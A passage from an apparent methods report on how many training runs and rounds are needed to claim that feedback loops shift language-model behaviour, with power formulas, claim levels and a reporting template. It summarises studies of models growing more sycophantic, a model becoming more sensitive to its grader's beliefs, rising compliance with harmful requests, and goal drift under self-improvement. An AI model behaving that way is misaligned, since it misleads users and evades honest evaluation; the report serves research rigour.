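The laboratory should record the size of each run's slope, not just its direction. In the example, each run has an 80% chance of an upward slope. A two-sided sign test on 14 runs needs at least 12 in the same direction, so its power is only 44%. *Memory or a Clock?* reports a similar loss of power for its grid-world agents. Detecting a 10-point gap in final success would take about ten paired seeds, but detecting the same gap in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would take about a hundred. Evaluation noise accounted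 for 76% of the variance in that verdict.

A claim about what fraction of runs shift requires a yes-or-no outcome for each run, and therefore many runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that no successes in eight runs is still compatible with a success rate as high as 37%. Reducing that upper limit to 10% would take about 35 runs without a success.

### A variance budget for reinforcement learning

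Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, gave reinforcement-learning researchers guidelines for such calculations. A recent version for language models comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the practical guide with the subtitle *What Broke & Why*. Verma's "variance budget" compares the final scores of two training methods:

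runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final score across training seeds. Verma puts it at about 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which gives:

| True gain | Seeds per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | about 99 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect a 6.3-point effect and 40 to detect a 3.2-point one.

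Verma warns that the standard deviation, σ, has to come from independent training runs, but one of the guide's examples breaks this rule. The guide reports that storing a model's weights in the 4-bit NF4 format instead of the 16-bit BF16 format cut σ from 0.085 to 0.029, and the number of seeds required from 56 to about 7.

The guide's appendix shows that each of these standard deviations comes from four evaluations on 30 competition problems. The same table gives a standard deviation of 0.041 for a model with no reinforcement learning, so the seeds must have varied the sampled answers and not the training. Four values per format are also too few to establish that the formats differ in variance, since a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The example therefore does not show that NF4 reduces the number of training runs a study needs.

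Verma also gives a typical example in which reinforcement learning on a model with 4 billion parameters took about 28 hours on one H100 graphics processor. If a whole run of a loop took as long, 14 runs would take 16 days on one processor and 46 runs would take 54. Verma advises adding 20% to 30% for failed runs.

Evaluation can be expensive too. For a search agent that worked over several turns, one validation pass took about 68 minutes, compared with about 50 seconds for a training step. The best number of prompts depends on the ratio of these costs:

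prompts per round = √( (C/c) × v/σ_b² )

C is the cost of training one run, c is the cost of scoring one prompt at every round, and v is the evaluation variance of the slope with one prompt per round. In the example, v is 0.441 × 400 = 176. If training a run costs as much as scoring 10,000 prompts at every round, the best number of prompts per round is about 1,300. The laboratory would then need 11 runs instead of 14, and the study would cost about 14% less.

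Extra replies should normally go to new prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that when the total number of replies is fixed and prompts are freely available, its own estimator has the lowest variance with one reply per prompt. The same reasoning applies to an average sycophancy score.

### When random steps accumulate

The formula for the slope assumes that each run follows its own straight line. If a run instead takes a random step at every round, the variance has another term. For independent steps with a standard deviation of σ, it is

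σ² × 6(R² + 2R + 2) / ( 5R(R + 1)(R + 2) )

In a long loop, this term is roughly 1.2σ²/R, while the evaluation term is roughly 12τ²/R³. Adding rounds therefore removes evaluation noise quickly and the effect of random steps slowly, but does nothing about lasting differences between runs. The table shows how many runs the laboratory needs to detect 1 point per round under each assumption, with evaluation noise of 2.1 points in both cases:

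| Rounds after the start | Runs needed, lasting slope differences of 1.0 | Total rounds of training | Runs needed, random steps of 2.0 | Total rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 56 | 35 | 70 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 | 14 | 56 |
| 8 | 11 | 88 | 7 | 56 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 5 | 80 |

With four rounds, the two assumptions give almost the same standard deviation for one run's slope, 1.20 and 1.22. The laboratory therefore cannot use the spread of slopes in a four-round pilot to judge whether longer runs would help. It would have to examine the steps within each run or let a few runs continue. The table also assumes that behaviour keeps shifting at the same pace, so longer runs would be a poor use of resources if the shift levelled off after round 4.

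For other patterns of chance, *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation* gives a general formula for the variance of the estimated effects:

V = (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹

X describes the design, including the measurement times, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the scores. A laboratory can include both random steps and evaluation noise in Σ. To estimate the two separately, it can use a model that *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* applies to animal numbers. In this model, the true level changes each year by a constant drift plus a random step, and each count adds measurement error. In a training loop, the drift corresponds to the average shift per round.

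### End points or every round

A laboratory that only wants to establish a net shift can leave out the middle rounds, which add little information about the total change. In the example, scoring 400 prompts at each of the five rounds takes 2,000 replies per run and gives the slope a standard deviation of 1.20. Using the same 2,000 replies at rounds 0 and 4 alone, and dividing the change by four, lowers it to 1.10, because the end points carry the most information about a straight line.

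Claims about the shape of the change require middle rounds. Suppose the laboratory wants to show an increase at every round and the true steps are 1 point each. Each observed step has a standard deviation of 3.1 points in a single run. Passing all four one-sided tests with 80% probability would take more than 100 runs with 400 prompts per round, or about 35 runs with 1,600. Extra prompts help much more here because each step depends on just two noisy scores.

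The laboratory also needs scores from middle rounds if it suspects an early rise followed by a plateau. *Bayesian sample size determination for longitudinal intervention studies* describes this pattern as common in psychological interventions and models it with the logarithm of time. For a loop that follows this pattern, scores from rounds 1 and 2 are more informative than late scores that differ little from one another.

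A sensible compromise is to save the model from every round but score only the first and last on the full set of prompts. Scoring the middle rounds on a small, fixed set of prompts is enough to catch garbled replies or a large reversal. The laboratory can score the saved models more fully later, provided it does so for every run and not just those with interesting end points.

### What pilot runs can estimate

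All these calculations need values for σ_b and τ. The laboratory can estimate τ from the replies of one model, but estimating σ_b takes several complete runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, followed by a power calculation for the smallest improvement that would matter.

Many laboratories have only three seeds, which leave the standard deviation almost unknown. If the slopes are normally distributed, the uncertainty is as follows:

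| Pilot runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | 80% upper limit, as a multiple | Effect of using that limit on the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.1 | × 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 1.5 | × 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.3 | × 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.2 | × 1.4 |

The last two columns use Browne's method, as described in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*. Browne recommends planning with an upper confidence limit for the standard deviation, so that at least 80% of studies planned this way have the intended power. The six invented slopes have a standard deviation of 0.93, which suggests that 9 runs would be enough to detect a change of 1 point per round. Using the 80% upper limit of 1.36 instead raises the number to 17.

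Clinical researchers have the same difficulty even with much larger pilots. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* finds that estimating a standard deviation precisely may take at least 70 patients, and that studies planned from pilot estimates tend to have too little power. Most laboratories cannot run a loop 70 times, so they should calculate the number of runs needed for several plausible values of σ_b, as Zhao and Edland advise.

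Published standard deviations give only a rough starting point. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models in several domains, reports results from three training seeds on a small Qwen model. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but the final scores of models trained by the Codex agent had standard deviations of 0.9 points in maths and 6.9 in code. With three seeds, the 95% intervals for these are 0.4 to 5.3 and 3.6 to 43, so even an eightfold difference is hard to interpret.

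The pilot needs the same recipe and behaviour as the main study, but it can have a different number of rounds because Zhao and Edland's formula takes σ_b and τ separately. Software such as the slopepower command, introduced in *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time*, estimates the variances from earlier data and then calculates the sample size for a new schedule.

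Short pilots can also help reject unstable settings. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) found that instability across seeds appears early in training, and proposed measuring early variation over a few seeds. A laboratory could pilot just the first round of a loop with ten seeds. This would expose a recipe that often fails at the start, but miss differences that grow in later rounds.

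A laboratory should not use the pilot's average slope to decide whether the main study is worthwhile. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* illustrates the danger with 20 simulated pilots of the same treatment. A rule based on the lower end of the confidence interval would have ruled out the main study after 9 pilots and allowed it after 11. The laboratory should instead base the smallest shift that matters on the decision at stake, and use the pilot to estimate variation and find practical faults.

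### Small models and shared checkpoints

A laboratory that cannot do enough full-size runs can repeat the loop many times on a small model and a few times on the large one. The small runs are especially useful for finding rare outcomes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 tiny models on artificial geometry tasks, changing only the seeds. After fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on a new kind of question ranged from 7% to 50%, although their final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band. Only 15 models scored at least 30%, so three runs would have had a 15% chance of including one of them.

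Yang and Park then reproduced one part of the explanation in two larger language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Transferring the internal representations of a strong seed to a weak one improved the weak seed's performance. This supports the mechanism but does not show that larger models vary as much as the tiny ones.

Small models can also be noisy substitutes for large ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and found that many benchmark scores varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed. A laboratory that estimates a standard deviation on small models should therefore check it in a few full-size runs before relying on it at that size.

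Branching is another way to save compute. The laboratory trains one model up to a checkpoint, copies it and continues training each copy with a new seed. Because the copies share their history, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats branches from one run as repeated measurements of that run and adjusts the standard errors accordingly.

Whether branching is worthwhile depends on how much compute and variation the branches share. Two branches that split after round 2 of a four-round loop take 6 rounds of training in total, while two separate runs take 8. For the same compute, the branches estimate the recipe's average slope more precisely than separate runs only if the correlation between their slopes is below one third. If each round adds an independent random step of the same typical size, the correlation is one half, so separate runs are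 better. If the shared part makes up 90% of each run's compute, as it might when it includes pretraining, branching is worthwhile up to a correlation of about 0.8.

Runs branched from the same model miss all the variation that arose before they split. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with fourteen new seeds each. For most of these models, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Results varied substantially across fine-tuning seeds only for models near the borderline between good and bad results. Fourteen branches from one model would therefore usually have produced consistent but unrepresentative results.

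Branches that split later in training may have more in common. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly changed copies of a network, then trained them with identical random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly. Pretrained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, although this depended on the task. Further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

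Studies that vary only one source of randomness from the start of training can come closer to the full variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

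Varying only one source of randomness may be less adequate when training is short. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), varying one source gave image classifiers the full variance after 64 passes through the data, but 25% to 40% less after one pass. Fine-tuning rounds are often short, so a laboratory should change every seed in the runs that support its claim about the recipe. It can investigate where the variation arises by branching runs, for example splitting some after round 1 and others after round 3, and comparing how far the copies drift apart.

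## Criteria for each strength of claim

The same scores can support a modest claim about two saved models but not a claim about the training recipe, so a laboratory needs to know which checks each claim requires. Existing reporting standards help with the measurements but offer little guidance on training rounds or repeated runs.

### What existing standards cover

Weak statistics are a problem even in evaluations of a single finished model. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 tutorial, argues that many evaluations lack the rigour needed for meaningful conclusions.

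*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every version of a model, checking automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and reporting the uncertainty of results. It also recommends that evaluators tune their prompts on different items from those they report, and keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. The guide describes preregistration as best practice.

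A laboratory that follows this advice has much of what it needs to compare two saved models. But the guide mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A claim that a loop makes a model more sycophantic involves both.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report results. In its February report on statistical models, NIST recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind their statistics.

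*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in AI model reports, and some of its criteria accept a general description of a whole suite of evaluations. A loop study needs more detail, because a judge's error rates can differ from one round to the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026) discusses the VERSIO-AI checklist alongside several others, including the 32-item REFORMS for science that uses machine learning, and TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI for medical studies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. None of these standards appears to set a minimum number of rounds or training runs for a claim about a loop.

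### Four levels of claim

The closest precedent is a single study, *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), which distinguishes claims about two trained models, claims about the type of question tested, and claims about the training procedure. The four levels below apply the same idea to trends over rounds. They are a proposal, not an agreed standard, and use the conventional 5% cut-off. Each level keeps the measurement checks of the levels before it.

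| Level | Claim | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | These saved models differ in this order | One fixed judge that scores all rounds together in shuffled order; the same prompts for every model; an interval for the change |
| 2 | This run moved in a direction | A significant test on the steps between rounds, or an unbroken rise over at least six measurements; checks for artefacts; a correction for selection |
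| 3 | The recipe shifts the behaviour | At least five complete runs for a one-sided sign-flip test, or six for a two-sided one; a control loop; an interval for the mean slope that lies beyond the smallest change that matters |
| 4 | The behaviour rises at every round | A significant increase at each step, averaged over the runs |

### Level 1: these saved models differ

Each requirement at Level 1 addresses a reason two equally sycophantic models might get different scores. A fixed judge keeps the scoring scale the same, and shuffled scoring spreads any remaining drift over all the rounds. Shared prompts ensure that neither model gets an easier set. The interval shows how much of the difference could come from sampled replies and the choice of prompts.

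A claim can meet these requirements even if the judge makes different errors on different models, so it should mention the judge. The invented data support this claim: "On the same 400 prompts, our judge marked the round-4 model's replies as sycophantic 7 percentage points more often than the starting model's (95% interval 3 to 11)."

The laboratory cannot put all five models in order. That claim would need a significant difference between each model and the next, and the count rose by only two replies in each of rounds 1 and 3.

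### Level 2: this run moved in a direction

A claim about a run's direction has to allow for chance changes that accumulate. Under the random-walk null, an unbroken rise needs at least six measurements to meet the 5% cut-off, or nine if the plan allows one fall. The probability of at most one fall is 9/256 (0.035) in eight steps, but 8/128 (0.063) in seven. A t-test on the steps can meet the cut-off with fewer measurements, but it assumes that the steps are normally distributed.

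The invented run narrowly fails both tests. It has only five measurements, and the t-test on its steps gave a one-sided p-value of 0.051. If the laboratory had named an unbroken rise as its only test, it could still pass with another rise in a fifth round. Looking at the first five scores would not increase the error rate, because five scores could not have passed on their own. For now, the laboratory can add only a description to its Level 1 sentence: "The score did not fall in any round, but accumulated chance could produce the same pattern."

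A Level 2 claim is also about the model's behaviour, not just the judge's scores, so people should label replies from the first and last rounds without knowing which round each comes from. The laboratory should check for garbled replies, leaked prompts and sampling seeds that repeat between rounds. If it picked sycophancy from a longer list of behaviours after seeing the results, it has to correct for having tested every behaviour on the list.

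In a run that passes all these checks, the model's behaviour shifts in a consistent direction, but that direction could still come from the run's random seed. The claim should therefore include the words "in this run" and leave out any cause.

### Level 3: the recipe shifts the behaviour

The sign-flip test sets the minimum number of runs. If a recipe has no direction, the probability that all five slopes out of five are positive is 1/32. For four out of four it is 1/16, or 0.0625, as Schröder points out about the four runs in that study. A one-sided test therefore needs at least five runs, and a two-sided test needs at least six, which can give a p-value of 2/64. With these minimums, the test passes only if every run moves the same way, so most studies will need more runs.

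Each run has to start from the beginning of the recipe, including training the first model. When Roe and colleagues reran loops that had amplified a trait, the trait grew again in some reruns that used the original first model, but almost never in those where they retrained it.

At Level 3, a test across runs can replace the test on the steps of one run, because the spread between runs already reflects accumulated chance changes. A loop with only two rounds can reach this level, even though two rounds are too few for a single run to reach Level 2 by an unbroken rise.

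The control loop shows whether the shift comes from a particular ingredient or from repeated training in general. It should run on the same hardware as the loop being tested. In *Break Step*, reruns of one loop with the same seed differed by up to 0.017 in their final diversity score, but runs of the same loop on two different computing clusters differed by up to 0.07.

The whole interval for the mean slope also has to lie beyond the smallest change that matters, since enough runs can make even a trivial slope significant. In the invented study, the six runs had a mean slope of 0.98 points per round, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 1.96. The laboratory had decided to ignore slopes below 0.5, so the result fails this criterion because the interval includes such slopes. Subtracting 0.5 from every slope and repeating the sign-flip test gives a one-sided p-value of 9/64, or 0.14. If the true mean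 and spread equal these estimates, the laboratory would need about 31 runs for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 0.5.

The slopes averaged 0.93 points higher than in the control loop, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.07). The data support this claim: "In six runs, sycophancy rose by an average of 1.0 percentage point per round (95% interval 0.0 to 2.0), but we cannot tell whether the recipe raises it enough to matter or whether feedback is the cause." If the first run's striking result prompted the other five, the laboratory should disclose this and report that those five alone give a p-value of 0.12.

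### Level 4: the behaviour rises at every round

The claim that the measured behaviour rises in every round is false if even one round is flat, however large the rises in the others. Each round must therefore pass its own one-sided test across the runs, as in Berger's rule for product inspection.

The invented study is very unlikely to pass. Its mean slope is a weighted average of the four mean steps, so at least one mean step must be 0.98 points or less. Given the evaluation noise and run-to-run variation estimated earlier, a mean step over six runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the step would have to be about 1.7 points to be significant.

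Individual runs may still fall in some rounds, so even a study that passes should include the words "on average" in its claim.

### Where published studies stand

In Schröder's study, whether the evidence from one loop is sufficient depends on how strong the claim is. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short computer programs and predicted what each would print. Programs that it got wrong at least once in four attempts joined a training pool, with the correct answers obtained by running them. Each round started again from the original model and trained it on the whole pool, which grew from 300 to 900 and then 2,100 programs. The study ran the loop four times, for three rounds each.

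Schröder decided in advance to count the loop as a success if every round beat the one before in at least three of the four runs. On an exam of 889 programs, every round did so in all four runs. However, the programs came from only 25 templates. After a correction for this grouping, the third round's gain was significant in only one run, or in two with a one-sided test.

The exam also consisted of programs that the starting model had failed in an earlier test, so the model's score could hardly fall in round 1. Schröder therefore tested the models on 2,340 new programs. Average accuracy at rounds 0 to 3 was 8.3%, 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7%. The overall gain was clear, but the first round's gain of 0.4 points had an interval of −1.6 to 2.3.

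Schröder then retrained the four final models on identical data with new seeds. One retrained model beat its original on 87 programs and lost on 57, an improvement by the study's own test (p = 0.0077), although only the seed had changed. A study can therefore have very strong evidence that two models differ without having good evidence about the training recipe.

A control trained the starting model once on 2,100 programs that the model had proposed itself, and reached 14.6%. The loop scored 2.1 points higher, with an interval of −0.2 to 4.6, which includes zero. The study gives good evidence that this kind of training raises accuracy, but does not establish whether the repeated rounds add anything.

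An average trend can also hide large differences between cases. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks and tracked an index of drift from its goals. The average slope was positive, at 0.0509, but the index trended upward on only 68 tasks and was flat or falling on the other 121. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

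The table assigns a level to each of these and earlier studies, based on its main claim of a shift. The assignments are judgements, because none of the studies used these levels.

| Study | Design | Strongest level supported | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder | 3 rounds, 4 runs | Close to Level 3 | One run too few; inconclusive control |
| Roe and colleagues | Restarted and continual loops under many settings | Level 1 for restarted loops that grew; close to Level 3 for continual ones | Growth rarely recurred in reruns of restarted loops; only 12 questions per trait |
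| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | 2 model families, 3 seeds | Level 1, with a very large change | Round chosen by its score |
| *Break Step* | 3 rounds, 8 models, mostly one run per condition | Close to Level 3 for the effect of replayed seeds | Few repeats for each model |
| Højmark and colleagues | 4 saved versions from 1 run | Level 1 | Too few measurements; one run |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks | Below Level 1 for upward drift | No interval for the average trend; tasks do not replace runs |

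### A reporting template

A short report on a loop could use the following template. It also works for a claim that behaviour did not change, if the laboratory replaces the smallest change that matters with an equivalence margin.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Level, direction, and whether it concerns this run or the recipe; the smallest change that matters; the date of the plan |
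| Loop | Starting model; restarted or continual; which data carry over; number of rounds; software and hardware |
| Measurement | Judge version and instructions; number and grouping of prompts; replies per prompt; order of scoring; error rates from human labels in the first and last rounds |
| Runs | Number started, finished and excluded; what each seed changed; whether an early result prompted later runs |
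| Results | Scores for every round of every run; flips in each direction between rounds; the slope of each run; intervals and the kinds of chance they include |
| Control | What the control leaves out; the difference between the two loops, with an interval |
| Selection | Number of behaviours, settings and looks at the data; the rule for choosing rounds; the correction |
| Counter-evidence | The result that would have counted against the claim, fixed in advance |

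Readers who have the scores and slopes of every run can repeat most of the tests under their own assumptions. For example, they can check whether a few unusual runs produced the average trend.

### When a developer can afford only one run

Developers can rarely repeat a full-size training run of a leading model, so they will rarely have the five runs required for a claim about the recipe. But a developer deciding whether to release one model mainly needs to know how that model behaves, which is a Level 1 question. The recipe matters more when the developer plans to train the next model in the same way.

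A laboratory can also learn more from one run by adding comparisons. Højmark and colleagues compared grader preferences with those of other authorities, and also tested their method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly all comparisons. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

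The honesty test also gave similar results on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again affected the early version of o3 only a little and the late version much more. These checks make it more likely that the late version really is more sensitive to graders. They cannot show how often another run of the same training would produce that change, though repeated runs on smaller models could offer a rough guide.

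### When the effect is very large

Very large effects need fewer runs if the laboratory assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report a 66-point rise in compliance with harmful requests. Suppose three complete runs had that average rise, and the smallest change that mattered was 10 points. The interval for the mean would lie above 10 points as long as the standard deviation between runs was below about 23 points. With two runs, the standard deviation would have to be below about 6 points. It can't be estimated from a single run.

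Three runs would be reasonable at Level 3 in such a case if the report states that it assumes normality. But three runs are too few to show how often the recipe raises compliance, so the claim should be about the average.

Similar results under other conditions also strengthen the claim. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found large rises with an irrelevant cue, "I like Owls", and with a simulated user who praised the model's refusals. The praise raised compliance from 31% to as much as 64%. One lucky run is unlikely to explain all of these results.

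A large effect can still come from a fault in the software. In *Break Step*, diversity collapsed by far more than the evaluation noise, but changing one line of the sampling script almost eliminated the collapse. Even large effects therefore need the artefact checks and the control loop.

### When a missed shift costs more than a false alarm

Strict thresholds could delay warnings about a harmful change. Under the planning assumptions used earlier, six runs have just under a 40% chance of detecting a true rise of 1 point per round, so a laboratory that waited for a statistically significant result before warning anyone would miss such a rise more often than not.

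The laboratory can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for action than for publication. Let C_miss be the cost of ignoring a real shift, and C_alarm the cost of acting when there is none. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real shift is higher than

C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If missing a shift is nine times as bad as a false alarm, raising an alarm is justified when the probability of a real shift is above 10%. A p-value does not give this probability, so the laboratory also has to judge how plausible a shift was before the study.

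A simpler approach is to use a looser test as an alarm. With a one-sided cut-off of 20%, the six runs would have about an 87% chance of detecting the same rise. The alarm would also go off for one in five recipes that cause no shift, so it should lead to more runs or a delayed release, not a public claim that the recipe is harmful.

For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval matters more than the lower end. In the invented study, the upper end is 1.96 points per round, or almost 8 points over four rounds, so the laboratory cannot assure users that the recipe is harmless. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Next to the average, the laboratory should report the steepest of the six runs, which rose by 2.1 points per round, or 8.4 points in all.

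How much evidence a precaution needs also depends on how much the developer gives up by taking it. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, since traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. If restarting barely reduces performance, a developer could reasonably adopt it after a Level 1 warning. Abandoning a valuable training recipe would require stronger evidence.
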